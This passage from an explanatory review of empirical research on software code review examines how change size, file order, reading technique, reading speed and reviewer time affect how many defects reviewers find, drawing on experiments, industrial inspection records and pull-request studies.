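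Whether size itself makes errors in a code change harder to find matters mainly to a team that can add review hours. If it does, increasing review time in proportion to length won't be enough.

Reviewers may not use extra time well. Participants spent 30 minutes on their first large change and found 3.7 errors on average, but they spent only 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. They had done worse on the small change than those who stayed, so the detection rates for large changes come from the better and more persistent reviewers.

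### Bugs that span distant code

The swapped values are an example of a delocalized defect, which is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The call looks fine until the reader compares it with the function's definition, which may be in another file.

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, argued that such defects are a particular problem in object-oriented programs, because these consist of many small pieces that call each other, and understanding one line can mean following a chain of calls through several files. Their evidence came from an experiment that Dunsmore describes in detail in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002). Forty-one third-year students had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of Java, which extended a library system they had programmed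 their own versions of. Two versions of the code had ten errors each, and students found an average of 6.3 in one and 6.7 in the other. On average, they found only about half an error more after the first hour.

On average, students caught 51% of the delocalized defects and 76% of the others. Every student missed one of the delocalized defects, a loop that deletes items from a list while working through it. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified the delocalized category by looking for what the hardest errors had in common. But in a second experiment, with 64 students and an equal mix of the two kinds chosen in advance, delocalized defects were again harder to find.

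The times at which students found errors suggest that most of them read the code from top to bottom. One error was a function call placed several lines too early, which readers could recognize only if they understood the function, and the function appeared further down. Six of the 18 students with that version found the error, five of them much later than its position in the code would suggest. If such bugs usually need a second pass, a reviewer who barely has time for one pass through a long change will tend to miss them.

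Holding one piece of code in mind while reading another takes working memory, the short-term store that people use during a task. Baum and colleagues measured it in 45 of their participants with a test that alternates between memorizing letters and doing simple sums. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects, but the correlation was modest (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1), and it was practically zero for other errors. A good working memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalized defects but didn't guarantee it, and the time people spent reviewing was a stronger predictor.

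The researchers found no significant sign that people with less working memory got worse by a larger amount on large changes, as they should have if overload were the main reason for missing errors. Still, the detection rate for delocalized defects fell from 76% in the small change to 35% in change A and 21% in change B, while the rate for other errors fell only from 50% to 35% and 41%. The small change had just one delocalized defect, so the steeper fall could be due to which bugs the researchers chose. But it is also what we would expect from the earlier calculation about contradictions, because a hurried reviewer has to take in both places to notice the problem.

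### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers start with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves are to the next file on the list. If they get tired or run out of time, they will probably review the last files less carefully.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 people review a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first file contained one bug and the last file contained another, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One bug was a corner-case bug, which mishandled a value at the edge of a range. The code should have given a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but it left out level 2. The other bug was a missing "break" command, which made the program charge the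 wrong shipping cost.

| | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug found | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break found | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Average time with the file on screen | 8.6 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

People found the corner-case bug 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, which sounds like a larger drop. Only the result for this bug is statistically significant, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 43 percentage points. With both bugs combined, people found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last.

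The shorter viewing time seems to explain about half of the drop for the corner-case bug. If 8.6 minutes gives a 61% chance of finding it, the random-search formula predicts 48% for 6.1 minutes. Fading attention or chance could explain the rest. About three-quarters of the participants thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

The change in the experiment was only about 250 lines long. Fregnan and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in larger changes, but they kept theirs short so that fewer people would abandon the experiment. They also counted comments on real pull requests of at most ten files from 138 projects. Later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come last. However, fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs.

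Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and its cause is unclear because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file. The measure also counts more than half of all files as buggy, so it probably includes many that were fine when people reviewed them.

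Showing a large change in a better order might help reviewers even if they get no more time. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli object that alphabetical order leaves reviewers to work out how the parts of a change fit together. They propose keeping related parts together and showing information before the reader needs it. Many developers would probably welcome this. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10% considered alphabetical order the best.

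The text editor experiment also tested this theory by showing most participants one large change in a good order and the other in a bad one. The median reviewer found 10.1 errors an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26) and the averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. The most promising comparison kept each file's parts together and varied only the order of the files and their contents. In that comparison, 18 people found a median of 8.7 errors an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one (p = 0.11). The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so the experiment was too small to show whether order matters. The people who gave up were also somewhat more likely to have been given a bad order, which could have hidden part of its effect.

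### Four structured ways of reading

Structured reading techniques give reviewers instructions for examining code, rather than a better order to read it in. The invented example below shows how four of them work.

A library lends books free for 14 days and then charges 20 cents a day. Borrowers can renew a book once. A programmer writes the code for late fees and makes three mistakes. The fee function starts charging on day 14 instead of day 15. Another file passes the borrowing date and the return date to that function in the wrong order. The programmer also forgets about renewals.

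**Checklist-based reading** gives the reviewer a list of questions, usually worded so that "no" points to a possible error. The question "Does every comparison treat the boundary value correctly?" should lead the reviewer to the mistake about day 14, and "Do the values in every call match the function's definition?" to the swapped dates. The reviewer may not notice the missing renewals unless the list includes a question about missing features. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) adds that checklists reflect past mistakes, seldom explain how to answer the questions, and can swamp reviewers in detail because everybody has to check everything.

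In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will depend on the work, and produces something from it.

- The tester writes test cases and works through the code by hand. A book returned on day 14 should cost nothing, but the code charges 20 cents.
- The designer draws a diagram of which function passes what to which, and notices that the dates arrive in the wrong order.
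- The user writes down how a borrower would take out, renew and return a book, and finds no code for the second step.

The products reviewers write, such as tests, matter because a reviewer can agree with a page of code without understanding it but must understand it to write a correct test.

Usage-based reading also follows the user's point of view, but the reviewer receives finished use cases, which are short descriptions of what people do with the system, ranked by importance. Suppose returning a late book comes first, renewing a book second and printing the annual statistics last. The reviewer traces the late return through all the files it involves, which should reveal the swapped dates and the mistake about day 14, and then does the same for renewals. The review ends when the reviewer runs out of use cases or time. This is the only one of the four techniques that has a built-in way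 to handle a shortage of time. If the hour ends before the reviewer reaches the annual statistics, any errors there go unnoticed, but they probably matter least.

In abstraction-driven reading, the reviewer starts with the functions that depend least on other code and writes a brief description of what each one actually does, such as "takes the borrowing date, then the return date, and charges 20 cents a day from day 14". The reviewer finds the first mistake by comparing this description with the library's rules. When the reviewer later reaches the call in the other file, the description shows that the dates are swapped, so there is no need to reread the function. The technique was designed for delocalized defects, and the next reviewer can also use the descriptions.

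### Which techniques find more errors

The early evidence for perspective-based reading comes from requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Laitenberger and colleagues summarize a 1996 experiment by Basili's group at NASA in which individuals using the technique did better on some documents than those using NASA's own method. Simulated teams using it also did better.

Laitenberger's group then ran three studies of code review with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Teams of two found more errors with perspective-based reading than with a checklist, and spent significantly less time per error. The researchers had expected individual readers to take at least as long with perspective-based reading as with a checklist, because of the extra writing it requires. The lower time per error means that the teams did not find more errors only by working longer.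 Reviewers usually find errors more slowly as a review goes on, so the teams would probably have found more in equal time too. But the studies were quasi-experiments, which lack the full random assignment of a true experiment, and they compared reading techniques rather than long and short code.

Related techniques have a more mixed record. Laitenberger and colleagues describe a method that assigns each reader one class of error. It beat checklists and unguided reading in several experiments, but two experiments with students did not confirm this advantage. Students using another method, which organized the reading around a system's inputs, outputs and files, found fewer errors than students without guidance, though differences in experience may explain this.

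In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin gave 23 master's students a design document for a taxi dispatch system. The document had 38 errors, nearly all of them real ones that the researchers had put back in. Eleven students read it with ranked use cases and 12 with a checklist.

| Importance of the error to users | Errors in the document | Average finds per reader |
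|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 75% more with use cases |
| Medium | 14 | 28% more with use cases |
| Low | 11 | 63% more with the checklist |
| All | 38 | 21% more with use cases |

The students with use cases had a significant advantage in finding the most important errors, but not in the share of all errors found (p = 0.10). The technique seems mainly to change which errors people find. The students with use cases also spent less time reading than the others and began finding errors about 20 minutes earlier. However, somebody had already written and ranked the use cases. A team without them would have to spend some of its review time preparing them, or review without them.

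Thelin and colleagues acknowledge that their document was small for a real project. In *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s Usage Based Reading experiment*, seven people who inspected the same document with the same technique did slightly better than the original group. This suggests the original readers weren't unusually good, but the replication had no checklist group, so it adds no evidence that use cases work better than checklists.

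Abstraction-driven reading did worse in Dunsmore's trials. In the experiment with 64 students, those using it took longer than unguided readers and did not find significantly more errors, although they found some that every unguided reader had missed. Another trial compared a revised version with a checklist and with a technique in which readers created scenarios from use cases and traced them through the code. Students had 90 minutes to review code containing 14 errors, eight of them delocalized.

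| | Checklist | Abstraction-driven | Scenarios from use cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Average errors found | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Detection rate | 52% | 44% | 41% |
| Average time | 72 minutes | 77 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Errors found per hour | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Readers using the checklist found more defects and took less time, but the differences in defects found were only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The checklist questions were unusually well suited to the task because the researchers had written them drawing on two earlier experiments with similar code. Abstraction-driven readers seemed relatively good at finding delocalized defects. More of those defects had a detection rate above 60% with that technique than with either of the others. Baum and colleagues cite a later experiment, from 2004, in which a related technique did increase the number of errors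 found per hour.

The sessions were also too short to show the technique's main expected benefit. Its written descriptions should save time when later code refers back to earlier functions, which happens more often in a large system than in a couple of hundred lines. The students spent time writing the descriptions but had little opportunity to reuse them.

Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether explicit instructions help developers with today's lighter form of review. The Swiss research magazine Horizons reports that the study, with about 70 participants, showed that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Like the student trial, this suggests that a checklist can do more than make people read for longer. But a reviewer who finds errors faster doesn't necessarily find a larger share of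 them, especially in a change too long to finish.

### Dividing the work among reviewers

Teams can also respond to a large change by adding people. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Toman and colleagues distinguish reviewers who all look for everything from reviewers who each have their own responsibility. They suspect that companies rarely use separate responsibilities because giving up the overlap seems too risky.

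Suppose three reviewers each have an hour for a 2,000-line change, and k is 300 lines an hour. Under the random-search formula, one of them alone would find 14% of the errors.

| How they divide the work | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Everyone looks for everything, and their misses are independent | 36% |
| Each takes a third of the lines | 36% |
| Each reads all the lines for a third of the error types, at the same k | 14% |
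| Each reads all the lines for a third of the error types, at three times the k | 36% |

Splitting the lines is a poor way to find delocalized defects, even though it looks as good as full overlap. If a bug depends on two places that fall at random among the three parts, there is a two-thirds chance that no reviewer reads both. Splitting by error type or by role avoids this problem because every reviewer reads every line. To match full overlap, though, reviewers must be three times as effective at finding their own type of error as they would be when looking for all types. That may be difficult, and nobody looks for an error that falls outside every role.

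In reality, reviewers who look for everything tend to miss the same errors, as the groups did in the spreadsheet experiment. They would therefore find less than 36%, and reviewers with separate roles would need a smaller gain to beat them. Laitenberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Porter's group in which two inspectors found significantly more than one, but four found little more than two. A fourth inspector might therefore be more useful if given a different task from the other three.

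The evidence that roles reduce the overlap in the errors reviewers find is mixed. The Bosch results support it, since the teams found more distinct errors. But Dunsmore describes an experiment by Regnell and colleagues, based on materials from Basili's group, in which reviewers acting as users, designers and testers showed no significant difference in the errors they found. If all three roles find the same errors, assigning different roles is no better than giving everyone the same one. The experiment was small and the students may not have been well trained, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

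Thelin's data support the same conclusion. The students with use cases and those with checklists found significantly different errors, so the researchers calculated what teams of two to six would have found together. Mixed teams were hardly ever better than teams in which everyone had use cases. Mixing techniques helps only if the weaker one catches enough additional errors to make up for having fewer readers use the better one.

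### Changes of thousands of lines

The largest change in the reviewing experiments whose sizes are known was 490 lines, and most were closer to 200. Dunsmore planned for at most 100 lines an hour, in line with the stricter industrial advice on reading speed. At that pace, a 2,000-line change would take 20 hours. A technique that works at 100 lines an hour may be useless at 2,000 lines an hour, because the reader has no time to write a test or a description for every function.

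*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers first scanned all the code and then went back for the details. Those who spent longer on the scan found errors sooner. If a reviewer has only an hour for 2,000 lines, the scan alone could take up the whole hour, leaving no time to examine the details.

Splitting large changes into smaller ones is a common suggestion. Baum and colleagues cite user studies in which separating unrelated edits had good results, including better understanding of the code. Such benefits are plausible when a pull request mixes several independent tasks. But if ten changes of 200 lines still get only one hour between them, each line gets no more time than before. Splitting would then raise the detection rate only if people search smaller pieces more effectively, which the text-editor experiment doesn't establish.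 Splitting could also put the two halves of a delocalized defect in separate changes.

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving developers a machine-written first review neither saved them time nor helped them find more serious bugs.

Usage-based reading may be the best fit when a reviewer has a fixed hour, because its ranking is still useful if most of the code will go unread. A reviewer could trace the two or three most important uses through a 2,000-line change and skip everything else. That should catch more of the errors that matter to users than reading the files in order until time runs out. It would still leave most of the change unchecked, and it depends on the ranking being right. For example, the most important bug could be a security hole in a rarely used function that the ranking puts last.

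## Industrial inspection records on size, speed and defects found

Software companies have kept records of their reviews since the 1970s, and most advice about how much code to review at once comes from them. The records cover professionals checking real work, often in pieces larger than any code in the experiments. But nobody planted errors in this code, so most of the records include only the errors (usually called defects) that reviewers found, not how many there were in total.

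### Formal inspection and its speed limits

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspection after about three years of use at IBM. A team of about four includes a trained moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. Each member first studies the code alone. One of them then explains it piece by piece at a meeting while the others look for errors, without discussing how to fix them. The code's author makes the corrections afterwards, and the moderator checks them.

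For operating systems and similar code, Fagan suggested planning for 125 lines an hour of preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At that pace, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines before fixing anything. Fagan also advised against meetings longer than two hours, because teams seemed to find a smaller share of the errors after that and to recover after doing something else for a while.

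Inspection rates were first given as conservative planning figures but later became limits. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) lists the rules as they stood after Fagan's 1986 follow-up. Under those rules, reviewers should prepare at about 100 lines an hour and at most 200, and meetings should cover about 125 lines an hour and at most 250.

One of Fagan's examples suggests that a single speed limit doesn't suit all code. At the insurer Aetna, teams inspected a business program of 4,439 lines, preparing at 709 lines an hour and covering 539 lines an hour in meetings. They found 38 errors per 1,000 lines by inspecting the design and the code. The programmers found another 8 per 1,000 in testing, and no more appeared in six months of use. The inspections therefore caught 82% of the known errors, at several times the recommended speed. This is only one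 program, and some errors may never have surfaced, but simple code can probably be read faster.

### NASA's page rates

In the early 1990s, NASA analyzed its own inspections and recommended ranges for team size, meeting length and pages covered per hour of meeting. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007) began combining records from several NASA centers to find out what makes inspections effective. The records were hard to combine because some projects sorted errors into many types and others recorded only whether they were major or minor.

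*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) drew on data from 2,529 inspections across 81 projects. Some records were incomplete, so the table includes only inspections with a page rate and gives the average number of errors found per inspection.

| | Within the recommended page rate | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and earlier | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
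| 1995 and later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |

In the older records, inspections that kept to the recommended rate found twice as many errors as those that didn't. In the newer records, there was hardly any difference, though 23 inspections are too few to rule one out. The researchers originally found a benefit in both periods, but the benefit in the newer records disappeared after they corrected data from some centers that had entered the team's combined hours as the length of the meeting.

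In the two periods combined, inspections within the range also found more errors per page, but they took more effort and found fewer errors per hour of effort. We would expect this if the easiest errors turn up first. A team with many documents and a fixed number of hours might therefore find more errors in total by reading faster than NASA recommends.

Inspections with meetings of more than two hours found 23.6 errors on average, compared with 7.1 for shorter ones. The extra time may not have helped people find errors, because a document with many errors takes longer to discuss and a longer document takes longer to read. Time spent on discussion could also explain part of the page-rate result, since a team that keeps stopping to discuss errors will cover fewer pages an hour.

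### The 2006 Cisco study

The review limits that programmers quote most often, 200 to 400 lines and 60 minutes, come from a 2006 study at the networking company Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes the study. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of changes to a teleconferencing product, covering 3.2 million lines. They used a web tool that showed the old and new code side by side and let them comment on any line. The founder of the tool's vendor told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that these were not formal inspections and involved no meetings.

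SmartBear, the vendor, ran the study and wrote up the results. It advertises the study alongside a Cisco manager's praise for the product.

- Review no more than 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.
- Read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour.
- Stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most.
- Expect to find about 15 errors an hour.

The evidence doesn't support treating such figures as firm limits, although *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text that cites work from as late as 2026, describes them as "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension".

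The errors that developers had logged in the tool weren't reliable enough to use, so Smart Bear took a random sample of 300 reviews and read the discussions. It defined an error as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that quotes the original chapter at length, reports that 61% of the reviews found no errors and that the average was 32 errors per 1,000 lines. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times that rate, and the rate fell steeply as changes got larger.

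The curve therefore depends on only about 117 reviews that found anything. The many reviews that found nothing also make other results look stronger than they are. According to the chapter, 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer errors per line than average. But a review that finds nothing is always below average, so at least 61% of all reviews, fast and slow together, were below average.

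The chapter also calls the number of errors found per hour constant, because 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 an hour regardless of size. If both percentages are for the same sample, about two-thirds of those reviews found no errors. The advice to expect 15 errors an hour probably applies only to reviews that found errors.

The results are also hard to reconcile. Errors found per line equal errors found per hour divided by lines read per hour. If the hourly number stays the same, the number per line can fall in larger changes only if people read them faster. Yet the study found no clear relationship between the size of a change and reading speed. Speeds varied widely, even among people reviewing the same code, and this variation may have hidden a relationship. Some of the smallest changes also had unusually many errors found per hour, which could explain part of the fall in errors found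 per line as changes get larger.

The 60-minute limit comes partly from dividing AgileConnection's maximum of 400 lines by its maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. The chapter also reports that people found far fewer errors after the first hour. They may have been tired, but the proofreaders in the earlier experiments could work for an hour without getting much worse. Reviewers who have already found the easy errors will also find fewer in the second hour, even if they are not tired.

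### The trap in errors found per line

If every review found 5 errors, a review of 100 lines would find 50 per 1,000 lines, and a review of 1,000 lines would find 5. A graph of errors found per line against lines reviewed would fall steeply and then level off, much like Cisco's. Part of the fall in Cisco's graph comes from dividing by the number of lines reviewed, which is also on the horizontal axis. The graph would have a similar shape if someone shuffled the error counts among the reviews at random.

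A fall in errors found per line could come from poorer reviewing or from cleaner code. Smart Bear used this ratio to measure how well people reviewed, while Fagan used it to identify bad code. In one of Fagan's examples, a module called Echo tops the list of error-prone code, with 4 errors found in 128 lines, and the team might decide to rewrite it. Under Smart Bear's interpretation, the same result would mean that Echo had good reviewers. Fagan noted that the ranking is valid only if inspections find about the same share of the errors in every module. Smart Bear's interpretation instead requires every change to have about the same error density.

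In about 15% of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the programmer had added comments explaining the change before anyone else looked at it. These reviews never found more than 30 errors per 1,000 lines and most often found none. Smart Bear concluded that the programmers had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code. In a sample of these reviews, reviewers often argued with the programmer's comments, so they were apparently paying attention. The argument is reasonable, but it treats a low error rate as a sign of clean code, whereas Smart Bear treated a low rate in large changes as a sign of poor reviewing.

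In some records, larger pieces of code seem to have fewer errors per line. Laitenberger and colleagues cite several studies, collected by Les Hatton, that found this. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, has similar data on two Java programs, a web server and a system for managing Hubble Space Telescope research grants. McCann counted how often programmers had revised each class, a unit of Java code. A class ten times as long had about three times as many revisions in the grants system and about two and a half times as many in the web server, so revisions per line fell by roughly 70% to 75%.

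The total number of revisions also grew much more slowly than length, so the ratio trap doesn't fully explain this result. Programmers revise code for many reasons besides fixing errors, so revisions are only a rough guide to errors. McCann suggests that people edit large classes more often and get more chances to notice mistakes in them.

Another possibility is that many small changes are repairs, which are easy to get wrong. McCann uses figures from the software researcher Capers Jones to estimate that repairs contain 80 errors per 1,000 lines and new code contains 50. The estimate for repairs is crude because it converts an 8% chance that a fix is bad into errors per line by assuming that every fix is one line long. AgileConnection's rule of thumb instead gives new code the higher rate, at least 50 errors per 1,000 lines compared with 20 to 30 in mature code.

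### Preparation effort and size at Lucent

One way to avoid the trap is to compare the total number of errors found with both the size of the work and the time people spent on it. Laitenberger's group did this with the 340 reviews at Lucent, of 145 specifications, 94 designs and 101 pieces of code.

They used path analysis, which starts from a diagram of possible causes. In their diagram, larger work leads people to spend more effort on preparation, and more preparation leads them to find more errors. Larger work can also lead people to find more errors directly, for example because it contains more of them. The analysis estimates a coefficient for each link. A coefficient of 0.5 means when the cause rises by one standard deviation, the effect rises by half a standard deviation, with any other cause held constant. The researchers took logarithms first because they expected each effect to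 level off.

| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size to preparation effort | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Preparation effort to errors found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size directly to errors found | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Size to errors found, both routes combined | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The combined figure adds the direct link to the route through effort. For code, the route through effort is 0.29 × 0.56, or 0.16, and the direct link is 0.13, which isn't statistically significant. Together they give 0.29. Preparation effort predicts the number of errors found much better than size does for code and specifications, but the two predict it almost equally well for designs.

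The top row matters most for long work. Size accounts for 3% of the variation in effort for specifications, 24% for designs and 8% for code, calculated by squaring the coefficients in that row. Reviewers evidently decided how long to spend mostly for other reasons. The median piece of code had 1,450 lines, and most reviews had three reviewers, who usually spent a combined two to eight hours on preparation. Even at eight hours, each of the three would have to read about 540 lines an hour to cover all 1,450, more than four times Fagan's planning rate.

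Preparation effort here is the whole team's total, so team size could explain the link between effort and errors found. But the link was also strong for effort per reviewer, with coefficients between 0.52 and 0.70.

It's less clear that the extra effort caused the extra finds. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections of compiler code, also at Lucent. They left preparation time out of their model because, they say, people who find more errors also spend more time on them. The number of errors that individuals found had a correlation of only 0.26 with their preparation time. The number found in the whole inspection had a correlation of 0.40 with the size of the code.

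Their inspections came from an experiment that randomly varied the team size, the number of sessions and whether the author fixed errors between sessions. None of these made a significant difference. Code size, the part of the compiler the code belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers together explained about half of the variation in errors found. The experimenters chose reviewers at random, so those two probably didn't just happen to get the worst code.

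These differences between people and between types of code are another reason to be careful with the Cisco curve. If the best reviewers tended to check small changes, or the most careful programmers tended to write large ones, errors found per line would fall as changes got larger even if size itself had no effect.

### Reading speed and the share of errors found

The Lucent studies counted the errors people found, so they can't show what share people missed. Better data come from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write ten programs and record their time and every error they find. From the seventh program onwards, they review their own design and code before compiling. Errors they miss can surface when they compile and test, so researchers can estimate what share of errors the reviews catch.

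Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs from the course, one of 371 and one of 246. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the errors, even after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. People who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the errors in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

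Paulk's earlier analysis of data from the same course compares these reviews with faster ones. The participants programmed in C and C++.

| Detection rate | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 50% | 57% |
| Code reviews, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 44% | 53% |

All the differences except the one for C++ designs are statistically significant. Paulk also estimated the effect of speed on code reviews, holding constant the programmer's ability, the program's size and the time spent writing it. Each additional hour of review per 1,000 lines raised the detection rate by two to four percentage points. Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours per 1,000 lines, so it would raise the rate by 10 to 20 points.

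There was no sign of a threshold at 200 lines an hour or anywhere else. Speed was also far from the main influence on detection rates, since it and the other three factors together explained only 8% to 10% of the variation. Many reviews found either all of the errors or none, presumably because the programs had so few. *Quality Is Free*, a later study of data from the course, reports a 53% detection rate for design errors in design reviews, within the range of Paulk's results.

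These programmers were checking their own exercises, which is quite different from checking someone else's work. Paulk also analyzed 162 formal code inspections from an industrial project maintaining a highly reliable system. The 31 inspections that exceeded the recommended speed found 72% of the errors, and the others found 61%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it is in the opposite direction from the one in the course.

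Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a hasty inspection did little harm. The teams may also have slowed down for difficult code, where errors are harder to find. Overall, the records support the idea that slower reading helps, but the evidence is much stronger for individuals reviewing small programs than for industrial teams.

### Longer code at the same speed

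Paulk's calculations also suggest that people in the course did not find a smaller share of the errors in longer code when they read it at the same speed. For code reviews, the estimated effect of an additional 1,000 lines on the share found ranged from a drop of seven percentage points to a gain of three, depending on the programming language and on whether Paulk excluded unusual cases. None of these effects was significant.

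The estimates are too imprecise to be very reassuring. For the C programs, with the unusual cases included, another 1,000 lines could plausibly cause anything from a 32-point drop to an 18-point gain.

The industrial inspections are more informative. At the same speed, inspections with 1,000 more lines had a detection rate three percentage points higher, with a plausible range from an 11-point drop to a 17-point gain. Excluding five unusual inspections changes the estimate to a four-point drop and makes the range about twice as wide. Paulk also found no significant effect of size in a small project with 15 modules, but only two modules had more than 800 lines.

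These records contain no clear evidence that length makes errors harder to find when reviewers keep to the same speed, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. They also don't separate bugs that span distant pieces of code from simpler ones. If length makes only the bugs that span distant code harder to find, the average detection rate could hide the effect.

### Longer code in the same total time

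McCann, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, describes the effect of reading speed with a straight line. If R is the number of lines per person-hour of preparation, the detection rate is

r = 1 − 0.00075R.

A formula from a confidential project gives a team's detection rate as 93% of errors at 91 lines per person-hour and 78% at 300. McCann's article uses simulated data with the same characteristics. The article's significance test implies that the line is based on only eight or nine data points, so its exact slope is very uncertain.

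McCann uses the formula to calculate the inspection speed that minimizes total hours of work. In the example, inspecting S lines takes 4S/R person-hours of preparation and meetings. The code has 40 errors per 1,000 lines, and each error that reaches testing takes 16 hours more than one found in inspection. The errors that the team misses add 16 × 0.04S × 0.00075R hours. The total is lowest at about 91 lines per person-hour, whatever the length of the code, because both amounts are proportional to S.

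Teams on the project averaged 600 lines per inspection at 300 lines per person-hour. Slowing down to 91 lines per person-hour would add about 18 hours to each inspection but save about 60 hours of testing and repairs. The best plan is to increase review time in proportion to length, as in the earlier model where each missed error does separate harm.

The formula also shows what happens if the team doesn't get that time and has, for example, four person-hours for preparation, whatever the length of the code.

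| | 200 lines | 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per person-hour | 50 | 500 |
| Errors present | 8 | 80 |
| Share missed | 3.75% | 37.5% |
| Undetected errors | 0.3 | 30 |

When the code is ten times as long and the review time is the same, there are ten times as many errors and the team misses ten times the share of them, so 100 times as many go undetected. The straight line can't be right at very high speeds, because under it nobody would find any errors above about 1,330 lines per person-hour. McCann therefore recommends a curve near the extremes. But under any formula in which faster reading lowers the detection rate, people miss a larger share of the errors in longer code when the time is fixed.

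Undetected errors per line could still stay about the same if longer code has fewer errors per line. Suppose a 400-line piece of code has 20 errors and a reviewer finds 15 of them in an hour. If errors increase with length as revisions did in the grants program, a 4,000-line piece has about 62. A reviewer who again finds 15 in an hour misses 47, so the missed share rises from 25% to 76%. But undetected errors per 1,000 lines fall slightly, from 12.5 to about 12. If the reviewer finds fewer errors because they are farther apart, undetected errors could instead rise to about 14 per 1,000 lines.

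## Records of pull request review, including AI-written changes

Most code review now happens through pull requests, without assigned roles, timed preparation or a set reading speed. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied projects that use Gerrit, a tool in which reviewers score each change positively or negatively. Gerrit merges the change once the scores meet the project's rules.

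The review tool logs each comment, revision and approval, along with the time and the number of lines changed. The project's later history shows whether anyone fixed or reverted (undid) the change. But the logs don't show how long anyone spent reading, so a change approved after nine hours may have been read for only two minutes.

Comments, rounds of revision and time to merge are evidence that reviewers paid attention to a pull request, but not that they found its errors. Only later fixes and reverts show errors that they missed.

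### Reviews of human-written changes

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues, done well before coding agents existed, which found that a smaller share of review comments were useful when a change touched more files. Reviewers may not have found fewer problems in those changes, though. If two of three comments on a small change are useful and five of ten on a large one, the useful share falls from 67% to 50%, but the number of useful comments rises from two to five. Kononenko and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring detection because they studied reviews that had missed bugs. By Farrag's account, they linked review quality to reviewers' workload, experience and participation.

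McIntosh and colleagues compared review records with later defects in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They counted the defects fixed in each component (a directory of code) during the six months after a release. In two of the four releases they studied, components with a smaller share of reviewed changes had significantly more defects. But in Qt 5.0, 222 of the 1,201 fully reviewed components (18%) still had a defect after release, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%).

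The next analysis covered only fully reviewed components, which excluded VTK because it had too few. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when more of their changes were merged without discussion. Approval by a change's author alone made a significant difference in Qt 5.0, as did hasty review in Qt 5.1.

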